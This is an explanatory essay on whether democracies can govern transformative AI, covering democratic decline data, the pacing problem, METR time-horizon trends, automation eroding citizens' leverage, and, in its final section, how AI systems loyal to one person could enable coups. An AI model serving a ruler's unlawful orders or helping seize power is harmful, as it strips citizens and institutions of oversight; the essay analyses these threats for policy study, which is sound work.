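# Can democracies govern transformative AI?

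## What transformative AI asks of democratic government

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly much faster. Governments will have to make decisions about it, as they did about factories and nuclear power. Democracies make those decisions through elections, legislatures, courts and public agencies. Many people doubt that these institutions can decide well enough, or soon enough, for most of the population to benefit. Their doubts are about both the technology and the institutions, which vary widely between countries and are weakening by several measures.

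The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project. Karnofsky compares transformative AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, then gives three more detailed criteria, any one of which is enough. An AI system could do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. Or it could itself be the driving technology, as with very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. A system could therefore qualify without matching people at everything. Even one that only interpreted surveillance data might qualify, depending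 on what governments did with it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that a well-funded state could already watch its population widely, and that whether this permanently helps authoritarian governments suppress dissent depends more on politics than on technology.

As of December 2026, AI has come part of the way to being transformative. The strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there, which is probably the closest AI has come to meeting Karnofsky's condition about scientists. More than a billion people use AI, but it does not yet do most of the world's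 paid work. Methods for controlling and monitoring the models remain imperfect. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (2025), Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek wrote that leading laboratories and researchers were converging on a forecast of systems that match or exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains within a decade. Some company leaders expected them in under five years.

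### The decisions that steering requires

Steering means deliberately influencing which AI people build, how fast, for which uses, and who gains from it. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list nine large problems that such systems raise, among them income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics, safety risks and the transition itself. These are research problems for economists. A government facing them has at least four decisions to make:

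- **Which risks to accept.** A model that speeds up drug discovery may also help someone design a weapon. Experts can estimate the danger, but no calculation settles how much of it a population should bear for the sake of a cure.
- **Who may build and use the strongest models.** A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. A government could leave such models to anyone with the money, license a few companies, restrict some uses, or build its own.
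- **How to share the gains.** Broad benefit means gains in income, health, security and freedom that reach most people as well as the owners of AI. If machines take over work that now earns wages, income will tend to move to whoever owns the machines, unless taxes, public services or wider ownership move it back.
- **How to correct mistakes.** Early rules for a new technology will be partly wrong. Someone has to notice, someone needs the authority to change them, and the public needs a way to insist when the people in charge would rather not.

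The last of these is harder when the technology moves quickly. Lawyers call the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it the pacing problem. Democracies add to the delay on purpose. Their law-making has many veto points, stages at which one person or body, such as a committee chair, an upper house or a president, can stop a proposal. Veto points protect people from hasty laws, but they also make a mistaken law hard to repeal. In a federal country, the national legislature may also use pre-emption, a national law that cancels or blocks state laws, and so end experiments in all the states at once. Regulatory capture, the bending of public rules to serve the industry they are meant to govern, is a real danger too, because the companies that build AI know the most about it and have the most money at stake.

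### Who controls a government, and what it can do

Elections alone do not provide every means of correcting a government's mistakes. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, distinguishes electoral from liberal democracy. An electoral democracy has free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, parties that can form and compete, and enough freedom of speech, media and association to make the contest reasonably level. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects everyone's civil liberties equally. Voters in a purely electoral democracy can still dismiss a government that handles AI badly, but between elections they have fewer ways to learn what it is doing or to stop it.

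State capacity, a government's ability to find things out, make decisions and carry them out, is a separate matter from who controls the government. In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) drew a closely related distinction between two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Chinese emperors had a great deal of despotic power and in principle owned the entire country, but they had trouble reaching anyone who was out of sight. Modern democracies have less despotic power and more infrastructural power. Their leaders cannot simply seize an opponent's property, but their tax offices collect income tax at source, which according to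 Mann no state could do before about 1850.

Despotism does not reliably increase a state's infrastructural power and may reduce it. Mann judged that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union mobilised their societies less fully in the Second World War than Britain did. He also thought capitalist democracies were strong against individuals but weak against dominant groups, which is a problem for a government that wants to regulate some of the world's largest companies. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on his concepts, argues that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, although the same channels give firms and civic groups ways to contest what the state does.

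The political scientist Francis Fukuyama took up infrastructural power when he tried to work out how to measure the quality of government. *What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. He leaves democracy out because including it in the definition would make it impossible to test whether democracy produces good government.

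Fukuyama proposes to judge a bureaucracy by its capacity, meaning its resources and the professional training of its officials, and by its autonomy, meaning how freely those officials can decide how to do their work. Officials with no autonomy are overwhelmed by detailed and contradictory orders, while those with complete autonomy set their own goals, as the German and Japanese militaries did before the two world wars. The best level of autonomy is somewhere in between, and more competent officials should have more of it. In Fukuyama's rough sketch, American officials had too little autonomy, and Chinese and Nigerian officials had too much.

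Tax collection is the most common measure of state capacity, because collecting taxes takes competence and the money then pays for other things. But a rentier state, which lives on income from resources such as oil or minerals and depends little on taxing its citizens, can be rich without having built that competence. Fukuyama suggests there is a case for leaving resource income out of the measure. According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013), a common theme in the replies to him was that he concentrates on governments and ignores governance by private actors. This is a large omission for AI, because the companies that train frontier models already make many of the decisions about who may use them and for what.

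A country can have either control or capacity without the other. The table combines the 2025 classification by Nord and colleagues with Fukuyama's sketch of capacity. It also includes Somalia, which is not in Fukuyama's sketch, as an example of a state whose central government does not control all of its territory.

| | Low state capacity | High state capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Democracy** | Nigeria | Germany |
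| **Autocracy** | Somalia | Singapore |

Nigeria's position is the least secure, because Nord and colleagues place it so close to the dividing line that it might count as an autocracy. Singapore holds multiparty elections, but they class it as an electoral autocracy, meaning that freedoms of expression and association, or the fairness of the vote, fall short. A government in Nigeria's position could adopt an excellent AI law and fail to enforce it, while one in Singapore's position could enforce nearly any law it liked, and its citizens would have weaker means of objecting. Moving up the table is probably easier than moving right. The Living Library's *Why Is Democracy Performing So Poorly?* reproduces an argument that building a modern, impersonal state is much harder than starting to hold regular elections, and that capacity in many democracies has not kept up with public demands for accountability.

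### The condition of democracy in 2026

Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's people, some 6 billion, lived in autocracies. Another 19% lived in electoral democracies, and 7%, around 600 million, lived in the 31 remaining liberal democracies, down from 17% in 2005. Many of the countries in decline show democratic erosion, the gradual weakening of elections, rights and checks on power, usually by elected leaders using legal means. V-Dem's term, autocratization, also covers coups and dictatorships that become harsher.

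The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, accounts for much of the latest fall in the liberal share. Nord and colleagues moved it out of the liberal category for the first time in over 50 years. They attribute the change to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency under Donald Trump, and find the steepest decline in the legislature's constraints on the executive. The American score on V-Dem's index of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in a year. V-Dem's steering committee calculates that only 36 of more than 25,000 yearly country scores since 1789 show a larger drop. The country's rank fell from 20th to 51st, according to V-Dem's announcement of the report.

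The new label is less certain than the fall in the score. The committee's range for the 2025 score is 0.51 to 0.62, and Nord and colleagues mark the United States as possibly still a liberal democracy. The 2025 figures also contain no new assessment of election quality, because V-Dem's experts score it only in election years. They rely on the 2024 vote, and the next edition will be the first to include the November 2026 midterms.

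Other organisations also see a decline. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, a Pew Research Center analysis (Schulman and Wike, 2026), draws on ratings from V-Dem, Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit and concludes that American democracy weakened in 2025. *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow*, a CNN report (Stelter), reports that President Trump often calls news organisations and other institutions biased against him, and that this view has motivated many of the actions V-Dem criticises. Some critics on the right dismiss V-Dem as "Soros-funded". George Soros's foundation is one of its many funders, along with Swedish institutions, the European Commission, the World Bank and the American National Science Foundation.

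A more serious objection concerns V-Dem's method. V-Dem asks researchers and other specialists to score features of a country's politics, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Typically five or more experts score each feature. A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are harsher or more lenient than others, combines the scores into indices and estimates a range of uncertainty. Because of that uncertainty, the true number of democracies might be anywhere from 74 to 95.

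The population figures depend heavily on India, which V-Dem classifies as an autocracy. Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026) notes that another dataset, the Lexical Index, still classifies India as a democracy. Reclassifying India alone, with its 1.4 billion people, would cut the share of humanity under autocracy from 74% to about 57%. Democracy has also declined more in large countries than in small ones, which is why Nord and colleagues can write that democracy for the average person is back to its 1978 level while V-Dem's steering committee writes that most countries are about as democratic as in 2015.

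Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), doubt that democracy is declining globally. They examined facts that need little judgement to record, namely whether ruling parties lose elections, how large the winners' margins are, and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of decline over the previous decade. Leaders may have turned to subtler methods that such facts miss, or experts may have grown gloomier after years of alarming news and marked their countries down. V-Dem's model would not detect a general shift in mood, because it assumes that each expert's standards stay constant over time. In *What We Do and Do Not Know About Democratic Backsliding*, their reply to critics, Little and Meng grant that both explanations may be partly true. *A Flawed Measure of Democracy*, in India's Open Magazine, adds that V-Dem's report does not name the experts who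 score each country.

V-Dem's researchers tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide lowers experts' ratings of their own countries. For *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 of the project's experts, 88% of whom believed that democracy was declining worldwide. Half of them, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country. Their ratings were 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but they did become more pessimistic about the quality of their country's restaurants, by 0.08. The researchers conclude that experts keep global pessimism out of judgments in their own field. That may be right, but the margin of error on the democracy question is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on restaurants, and a single survey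 question is a weak substitute for ten years of headlines. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that American specialists who had scored for V-Dem were no more pessimistic than other specialists, but this does not rule out pessimism shared by both groups.

The dispute matters less for the United States than for the world as a whole, because Little and Meng's evidence predates 2025 and deals mostly with elections. The American decline is in legislative oversight and press freedom, which they agree are hard to measure without relying on judgement. Whether AI has contributed to any of this is a separate question.

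People who accept these facts still disagree about what follows for AI. Some argue that weak governance will delay and misdirect the benefits of AI. Others fear that AI will remove governments' reasons to answer to their citizens. A less worried group expects existing institutions to adapt to AI, as they have to earlier technologies. Another group would leave the main decisions to the companies that build the models, or to national executives. Some hope to use AI to rebuild democratic decision-making.

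## The case that weak governance delays and misdirects AI's benefits

People who expect weak governance to waste much of what AI could offer seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Assembled from its parts, it goes roughly like this:

1. Left to themselves, markets supply too little safety and spread the gains too narrowly.
2. Correcting this takes collective decisions, which bind everyone, including companies that would rather not comply.
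3. Good collective decisions take institutions that can learn what is happening, decide, enforce the decision and revise it.
4. Where institutions do these things badly, the correction comes late or serves the wrong ends.
5. Early choices about a technology are hard to undo, so the damage from a late or misdirected correction lasts.

If all this is right, a badly governed country will get less from AI than it would under better institutions, and the benefits will come later and reach fewer people. AI could still do a great deal of good there.

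### Why markets may not be enough

The claim about safety rests on standard economics. A company that releases a powerful model collects the revenue, but people outside the company bear much of the loss if someone uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, so the company will tend to spend less on safety than those people would want. Competition makes this worse, because a company that tests for an extra six months may lose customers to one that doesn't.

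Companies have their own reasons to be careful, since customers avoid unreliable products and courts can award damages. Markets have also spread AI use very quickly. So the premise looks weak as a claim about access to AI. It is stronger as a claim about dangers to people who neither buy nor sell AI, and about who owns the companies that earn the profits.

At least one leading AI company accepts that collective decisions are necessary. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post on its progress toward automating AI research, OpenAI wrote that artificial general intelligence must be "democratically governed" if it is to benefit all of humanity. Such a statement is easy for a company to make, but it does show that the industry's critics aren't alone in holding this premise. Specialists in AI policy worry about concentrated power too. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen,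 Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in mid-2024. In the first round, 55% were especially concerned about the concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, compared with 46% for disinformation and 32% for economic disruption.

### Delay and misdirection

Delay can mean that a useful product reaches people late, or that a harm goes unaddressed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives an example of the first. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine almost a month after the results of the final trial came out. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. A medicine designed by AI would have to wait for the same approval process.

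This delay is hard to blame on weak institutions, and it shows that a government can have plenty of state capacity and still be slow. The FDA is a strong institution with expert staff, and drug companies obey it. If the notice rule caused the delay, the problem was a procedure that gives outsiders time to prepare but was badly suited to a pandemic.

Social media is the usual example of a harm left unregulated. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, an October 2026 column in the British magazine Prospect, Rusbridger observes that twenty years after Facebook opened to the public, legislators are still struggling to decide how, or even whether, to regulate such services. He blames ignorance, and recalls a senator who asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could make money from a free product. Ignorance is probably only part of the explanation, since better-informed legislators would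 still have had to argue about how much harm social media does and how far governments should interfere with speech.

Weak governance can also misdirect AI's benefits if rules or public money serve a narrow interest, even if they arrive promptly. For example, Congress began regulating American airline fares and routes in 1938 to steady a young and unstable industry. Over the next forty years, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which ran the system for most of that time, did not let in a single new major airline, and the fares it approved protected the existing ones. The board enforced its rules effectively, and this hurt passengers. Congress dismantled the system in 1978. A licensing system for frontier models could similarly protect the largest AI companies if they wrote the conditions for a licence.

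American AI policy already faces accusations of misdirection. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) alleges that the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testing centre, "sat on" a chip-smuggling case for a year. Kornbluh was President Obama's ambassador to the OECD and writes as an opponent of the Trump administration. A slow investigation does not show that anyone bent a rule to help a company. She quotes President Trump's stated position that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology, and a sincere belief in light regulation would explain much of what she objects to.

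Slowness and capture need different remedies. Faster procedures would help an honest but slow legislature, but a captured one would use them to pass bad laws sooner.

### Why corrections come late

The oldest explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments could easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, people have built businesses, habits and infrastructure around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In Collingridge's example, a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting, and advised governments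 to prefer options whose errors could be found early and corrected at low cost.

Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the dilemma may be nowhere more apparent than in AI, because the risks are hard to predict until a system is in wide use. However, other people know some of what governments don't. Rusbridger points out that before the 2008 financial crisis, almost all the experts on complex derivatives worked at the firms that were getting into trouble. AI has a similar problem. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at one of the leading companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but legislators cannot check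 most of the evidence behind them. Even full disclosure would not have resolved every question, since METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

The pacing problem is about speed, whereas Collingridge was mostly concerned with knowledge. The legal scholar Gary Marchant gave it its best-known treatment in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. He argued that law lags behind technology partly because technology develops quickly, but also because lawmakers write statutes as if current technology won't change. He added that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating the law as procedures pile up and political disagreement hardens. The gap can therefore widen even when a technology develops at a steady pace.

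*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, is about disagreement among the people and bodies that can block changes to a country's policies, including the parties in a governing coalition. Tsebelis showed that the number of these players matters less than how far apart their preferences are.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly a country regulates AI, and two veto players prefer 3 and 7. If current policy is at 5, any change moves it further from what one of them wants, and that player will block it. The same is true of any policy between 3 and 7. Adding a third veto player who wants 5 doesn't change this range, but adding one who wants 9 widens it to between 3 and 9.

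New technology complicates this, because a law can stay the same on paper while its effect changes. If AI gains so many uses outside the existing law that a policy which used to amount to 5 now amounts to 1, the players at 3 and 7 would both like something stricter, and they can agree on any point between 1 and 5. Veto players can therefore still respond to AI, but they tend to wait until the situation is bad enough for all of them to prefer a change. A single extra veto player who is content with 1, such as a committee chair close to the industry, can postpone the response indefinitely, and that delay is then a form of capture.

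### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could make the pacing problem about ten times worse. They estimate that the world's total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, the combined effort would start to grow at roughly the AI rate. They conclude that advanced AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

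To show what this would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, the first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have made a quite different and much riskier decision.

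If everything sped up equally, history would run faster but turn out the same. But people think, talk and learn at the speed they always have, and many institutions meet on fixed schedules. In a second thought experiment that illustrates this problem, the last century's technology arrives at its usual pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

They do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall, and they expect AI advisers to help with decisions, perhaps a lot. They also expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or costly experiments, including drug development, to speed up less. Many of the hoped-for benefits are medical, and some of their delay would come from the time it takes to test drugs on people, which better institutions could only partly shorten. Dangers that consist mainly of software, such as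 automated hacking, would not face this delay.

The prospect of a century of progress in a decade is a forecast that depends on AI replacing human researchers. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think several of the preparations they recommend, such as agreements to share power and reforms to slow-moving institutions, would have to begin before any such acceleration.

### How far AI could move while a law is pending

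A rough calculation illustrates the gap at present speeds. Suppose a law takes 36 months from first draft to taking effect, though real laws vary a good deal. The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model is likely to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

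METR revised its estimates on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The length of task that the best models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information. At that rate, it would double ten times in 36 months. If a law took that long to go from first draft to taking effect, models would by then be handling tasks about a thousand times as long as when drafting began.

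The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January version of the estimates, gives three other doubling times, depending on which years the trend covers.

| Basis of the trend | Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 | about 1,000 times |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 12.3 | about 5,000 times |
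| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 8.4 | about 330 times |
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 5.6 | about 50 times |

Something close to the top row has already happened once. METR estimated that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 could finish tasks that take a person 3.6 minutes. Faisal reports that, three years later, the best models can finish tasks that take about a working week, or 40 hours. That is an increase of nearly 670 times, or a little over nine doublings. The comparison is loose because METR changed its tasks in between, but a legislature that began work on an AI law in late 2023 and finished in late 2026 would have started with a very different technology in mind.

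Another ten doublings would be much harder to interpret. Starting from a working week, they would lead to tasks that take an expert about twenty years, and hardly any such tasks exist as single, self-contained jobs. For its January estimates, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

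Some doublings of AI's time horizon are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models went from 3 minutes to 30 between 2023 and early 2025, which probably makes trends that include those years look a little too steep.

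A bigger doubt is whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. Developers can train models intensively on tasks that a computer can check, and most of METR's tasks are of that kind. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI staff give agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents complete 46% of them. That is about the success rate METR uses for its headline figure, but these tasks are only roughly a tenth as long as a working week.

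Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measures on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, horizons on real work would trail the benchmark by 18 months but still double ten times while the law was pending. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, ten doublings is an overestimate for real work, perhaps a large one.

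The calculation measures how much the technology is likely to change after lawmakers study it. That is a serious problem for a law that lists particular abilities to test for, whereas a law against fraud can go unchanged for decades. The calculation does not measure harm. Ten doublings let a model handle tasks about a thousand times as long, but they do not make it a thousand times as dangerous. Some dangers have a threshold. Once a model can break into a hospital's network, further doublings may add little, and a single doubling just before that point could matter more than the other nine. Other dangers depend mainly on how many people use a model or how well its targets defend themselves.

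### Objections to the argument

Hasty AI laws could target the wrong danger or protect the companies that happen to be leading at the time. If Parliament had based its car policy on the report of the royal commission that worried about dust, Britain's rules would have focused on tarring roads rather than on more serious dangers. The 1938 airline law protected the airlines that were leading when it passed. Legislating more slowly prevents some of these mistakes.

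The reply is that veto players are a poor filter, because they block proposals they dislike, whether or not the proposals are good. Doing nothing is also a policy when the technology is changing, because the effect of existing law changes too. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree with the objectors that deliberation improves decisions, a view that Robert Kennedy's remark supports, but they disagree about how much time there will be. The case for waiting seems good when a mistake would be reversible and the facts are still coming in, but it is poor when waiting closes off an option. For example, if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), people around the world can download copies, and no later law can recall them.

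A second group of critics accepts that speed is a problem and proposes to solve it by drafting laws differently. Legislators can regulate effects rather than particular technologies. They can add a sunset clause, which makes a law lapse on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, or set up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision before the final rules apply. Kornbluh would have Congress set firm deadlines for an expert agency, with default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses them. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned dumping untreated waste on land from set dates unless the regulator had issued treatment standards by then. In Tsebelis's terms, a strict default moves the starting point, so companies that would normally gain from delay have a reason to want the agency to finish.

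These devices probably shorten the gap, but they still depend on legislatures and agencies to act. A sunset clause sends the law back to the same divided legislature, and an agency can update a standard only if it notices that the standard is out of date. The experts Ojanen and colleagues consulted largely agreed that whether European AI law lasts will depend more on practical implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. The panel was small, and only three of its responses came from industry. Flexible rules are also easier to weaken. The European Union designed its AI Act to outlast changes in technology, but by 2025 the European Commission was already proposing to deregulate under pressure from international competition.

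Many harms need no new law, and this objection limits the argument most. Laws on fraud, hacking, discrimination, negligence and defective products already apply to people and companies that use AI. Courts can apply these laws without waiting 36 months, so the doubling calculation is mostly irrelevant to the harms they cover.

Defenders of the argument can concede all of this and keep a narrower version. Lawsuits usually come after the damage, and they work best when a victim knows what happened and a defendant can pay. They do little about a disaster too large for any company to compensate, or about risks that only the company knows of. Existing law also largely leaves the distribution of gains unchanged, apart from the effects of current taxes on wages and machines. New collective decisions matter most for these problems, which a legislature can't leave to the courts.

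## The case that AI removes the reasons governments answer to citizens

One argument holds that rulers answer to the public largely because they need people to pay taxes, do the country's work, fight its wars and staff its offices, and people can refuse. If AI and robots could do all of this, citizens would have little left to withhold, and rulers would lose less by ignoring them. Elections and rights might survive for a while, but the powerful would have fewer reasons to respect them. This argument is more pessimistic than most complaints about slow or captured legislatures, which assume that governments have a reason to serve most citizens but do it badly.

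### Why rulers gave up power

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson developed the best-known account of the history behind this argument, most fully in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They wanted to explain why a rich elite would give the vote to a poorer majority that will probably tax it. In their account, the majority has real power only occasionally, when a war or a slump makes revolt possible. The elite can respond with force or promise to share more of its wealth. But the majority knows that the elite can break this promise once the threat of revolt has passed. Extending the vote makes the promise believable because it gives the majority a say over future taxes too.

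When revolt threatens and promises no longer calm the majority, the elite weighs two possible losses: what it expects to lose under democracy, mostly through taxes (D), and what it would lose by repressing the majority, including the damage to trade and the risk that soldiers won't shoot (R). It concedes democracy if D is smaller than R.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, applied this reasoning to automation in his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021). He explains that industrialisation lowered D. An aristocrat's land was fairly easy to divide up, but dividing up a car factory would wreck it, and its owner could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrialists also gained from public schools, which educated their future workers. R rose because workers crowded into cities, governments armed them in large numbers, and unrest in one industry could disrupt several others.

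Full automation would reverse much of this. Machines don't strike or resist conscription, and if they can also break up protests, R would fall sharply. D would rise, because people without wages would probably vote for heavy redistribution, and the owners of the machines would gain nothing from educating these people. Garfinkel was thinking about change over centuries, and he warned against trusting any theory of democratisation too much. He also put weight on the simple fact that nearly all states were dictatorships until about two hundred years ago.

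Fear of revolt may not have been the main reason elites made concessions. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a research review, points out that countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per hundred people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. But guns are a poor measure of what a population can do to its rulers. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006, and found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. The nonviolent campaigns often won by persuading workers, officials and soldiers to stop cooperating, and automation would weaken that kind of pressure.

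War between states is another explanation, and von Knebel finds it more convincing. Governments needed large armies of willing citizens and taxes to pay for them, and they offered political rights in return. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. If this explanation is better, the leverage argument still mostly holds, because autonomous weapons would reduce the need for soldiers too.

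### How the dependence could fade

Citizens could lose their leverage over government without anyone plotting against democracy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways people keep a government working in their interest. They vote and campaign, and they also do the government's work, which may matter more. Most taxpayers pay without being forced, officials use their judgement when a rule produces an absurd result, and police officers can refuse an order. People easily overlook this cooperation because no state has ever managed without it.

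Each step a government takes to replace people with AI could look sensible at the time. Automating a tax office saves money. A country that relies on human soldiers while its rivals build autonomous weapons may fall behind. AI officials, if the government can control them, don't take bribes or build a following of their own. Citizens might enjoy less crime and quicker services for years. Kulveit and colleagues worry that citizens would also find it harder to change anything they disliked, because politicians would depend on AI to draft, explain and carry out laws, and protests would no longer be much of a threat to the government.

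Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. Once most revenue comes from companies that run on AI, educating people brings in much less. Drago and Laine consider the objection that parents will always want human teachers, but reply that their wish won't help if nobody with money has a reason to fund schools. In a working democracy, however, voters can insist on a school whether or not it pays for itself, so the argument holds only if the powerful also stop obeying voters.

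### A state budget before and after

A simple budget shows how much the incentives could change. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. Suppose an economy produces 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. The government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 20%. AI then doubles output but cuts the wage share to 10%, while tax rates stay the same.

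| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Capital income | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on capital income | 8 | 36 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 42 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |
| Extra revenue if better schooling raises wages by 10% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The government is richer, and it needs workers much less. Schooling that raises wages by 10% used to increase revenue by about 7%, and now increases it by just over 1%. A general strike would once have stopped nearly everything, including the profits that the government taxes. If the machines can run without people, a strike now costs the government at most 6 of the 42 it collects.

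Workers' take-home pay has meanwhile fallen from 42 to 14. The government would need 54 to replace the lost 28 and still spend 26 on everything else. It could collect that much by raising the tax on capital income from 20% to about 27%, provided the higher rate didn't shrink the economy. The country could therefore afford to look after its workers, but it might not choose to.

Even if the government chose to be generous, its relationship with citizens would change. Workers who used to pay the state 18 would now pay it 6 and receive 28. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a government that provides most people's income gains leverage over them just as they lose theirs over it. Redistribution would solve the economic problem, but it would also make everyone depend more on the government staying honest.

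The budget leaves out sales taxes and the ownership of capital. If ordinary people own much of the capital through pension funds, they still pay most of the tax, though they couldn't halt production by refusing to work. The budget also assumes that wages fall. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes averaged 11.5% of revenue across members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

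### A faster route

A change in the tax base would probably take years, but seizing power might be faster because it requires controlling a few institutions rather than a whole economy. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone trying to take power illegally has always needed many helpers, and that AI could replace those helpers.

The people a leader relies on to carry out orders sometimes refuse. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, he sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but its members still met and voted the decree down. The Constitutional Court later partly credited soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. A force of robots built to obey the president might have cleared the building.

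Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A head of government or a general could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that follow that person's orders, lawful or not.
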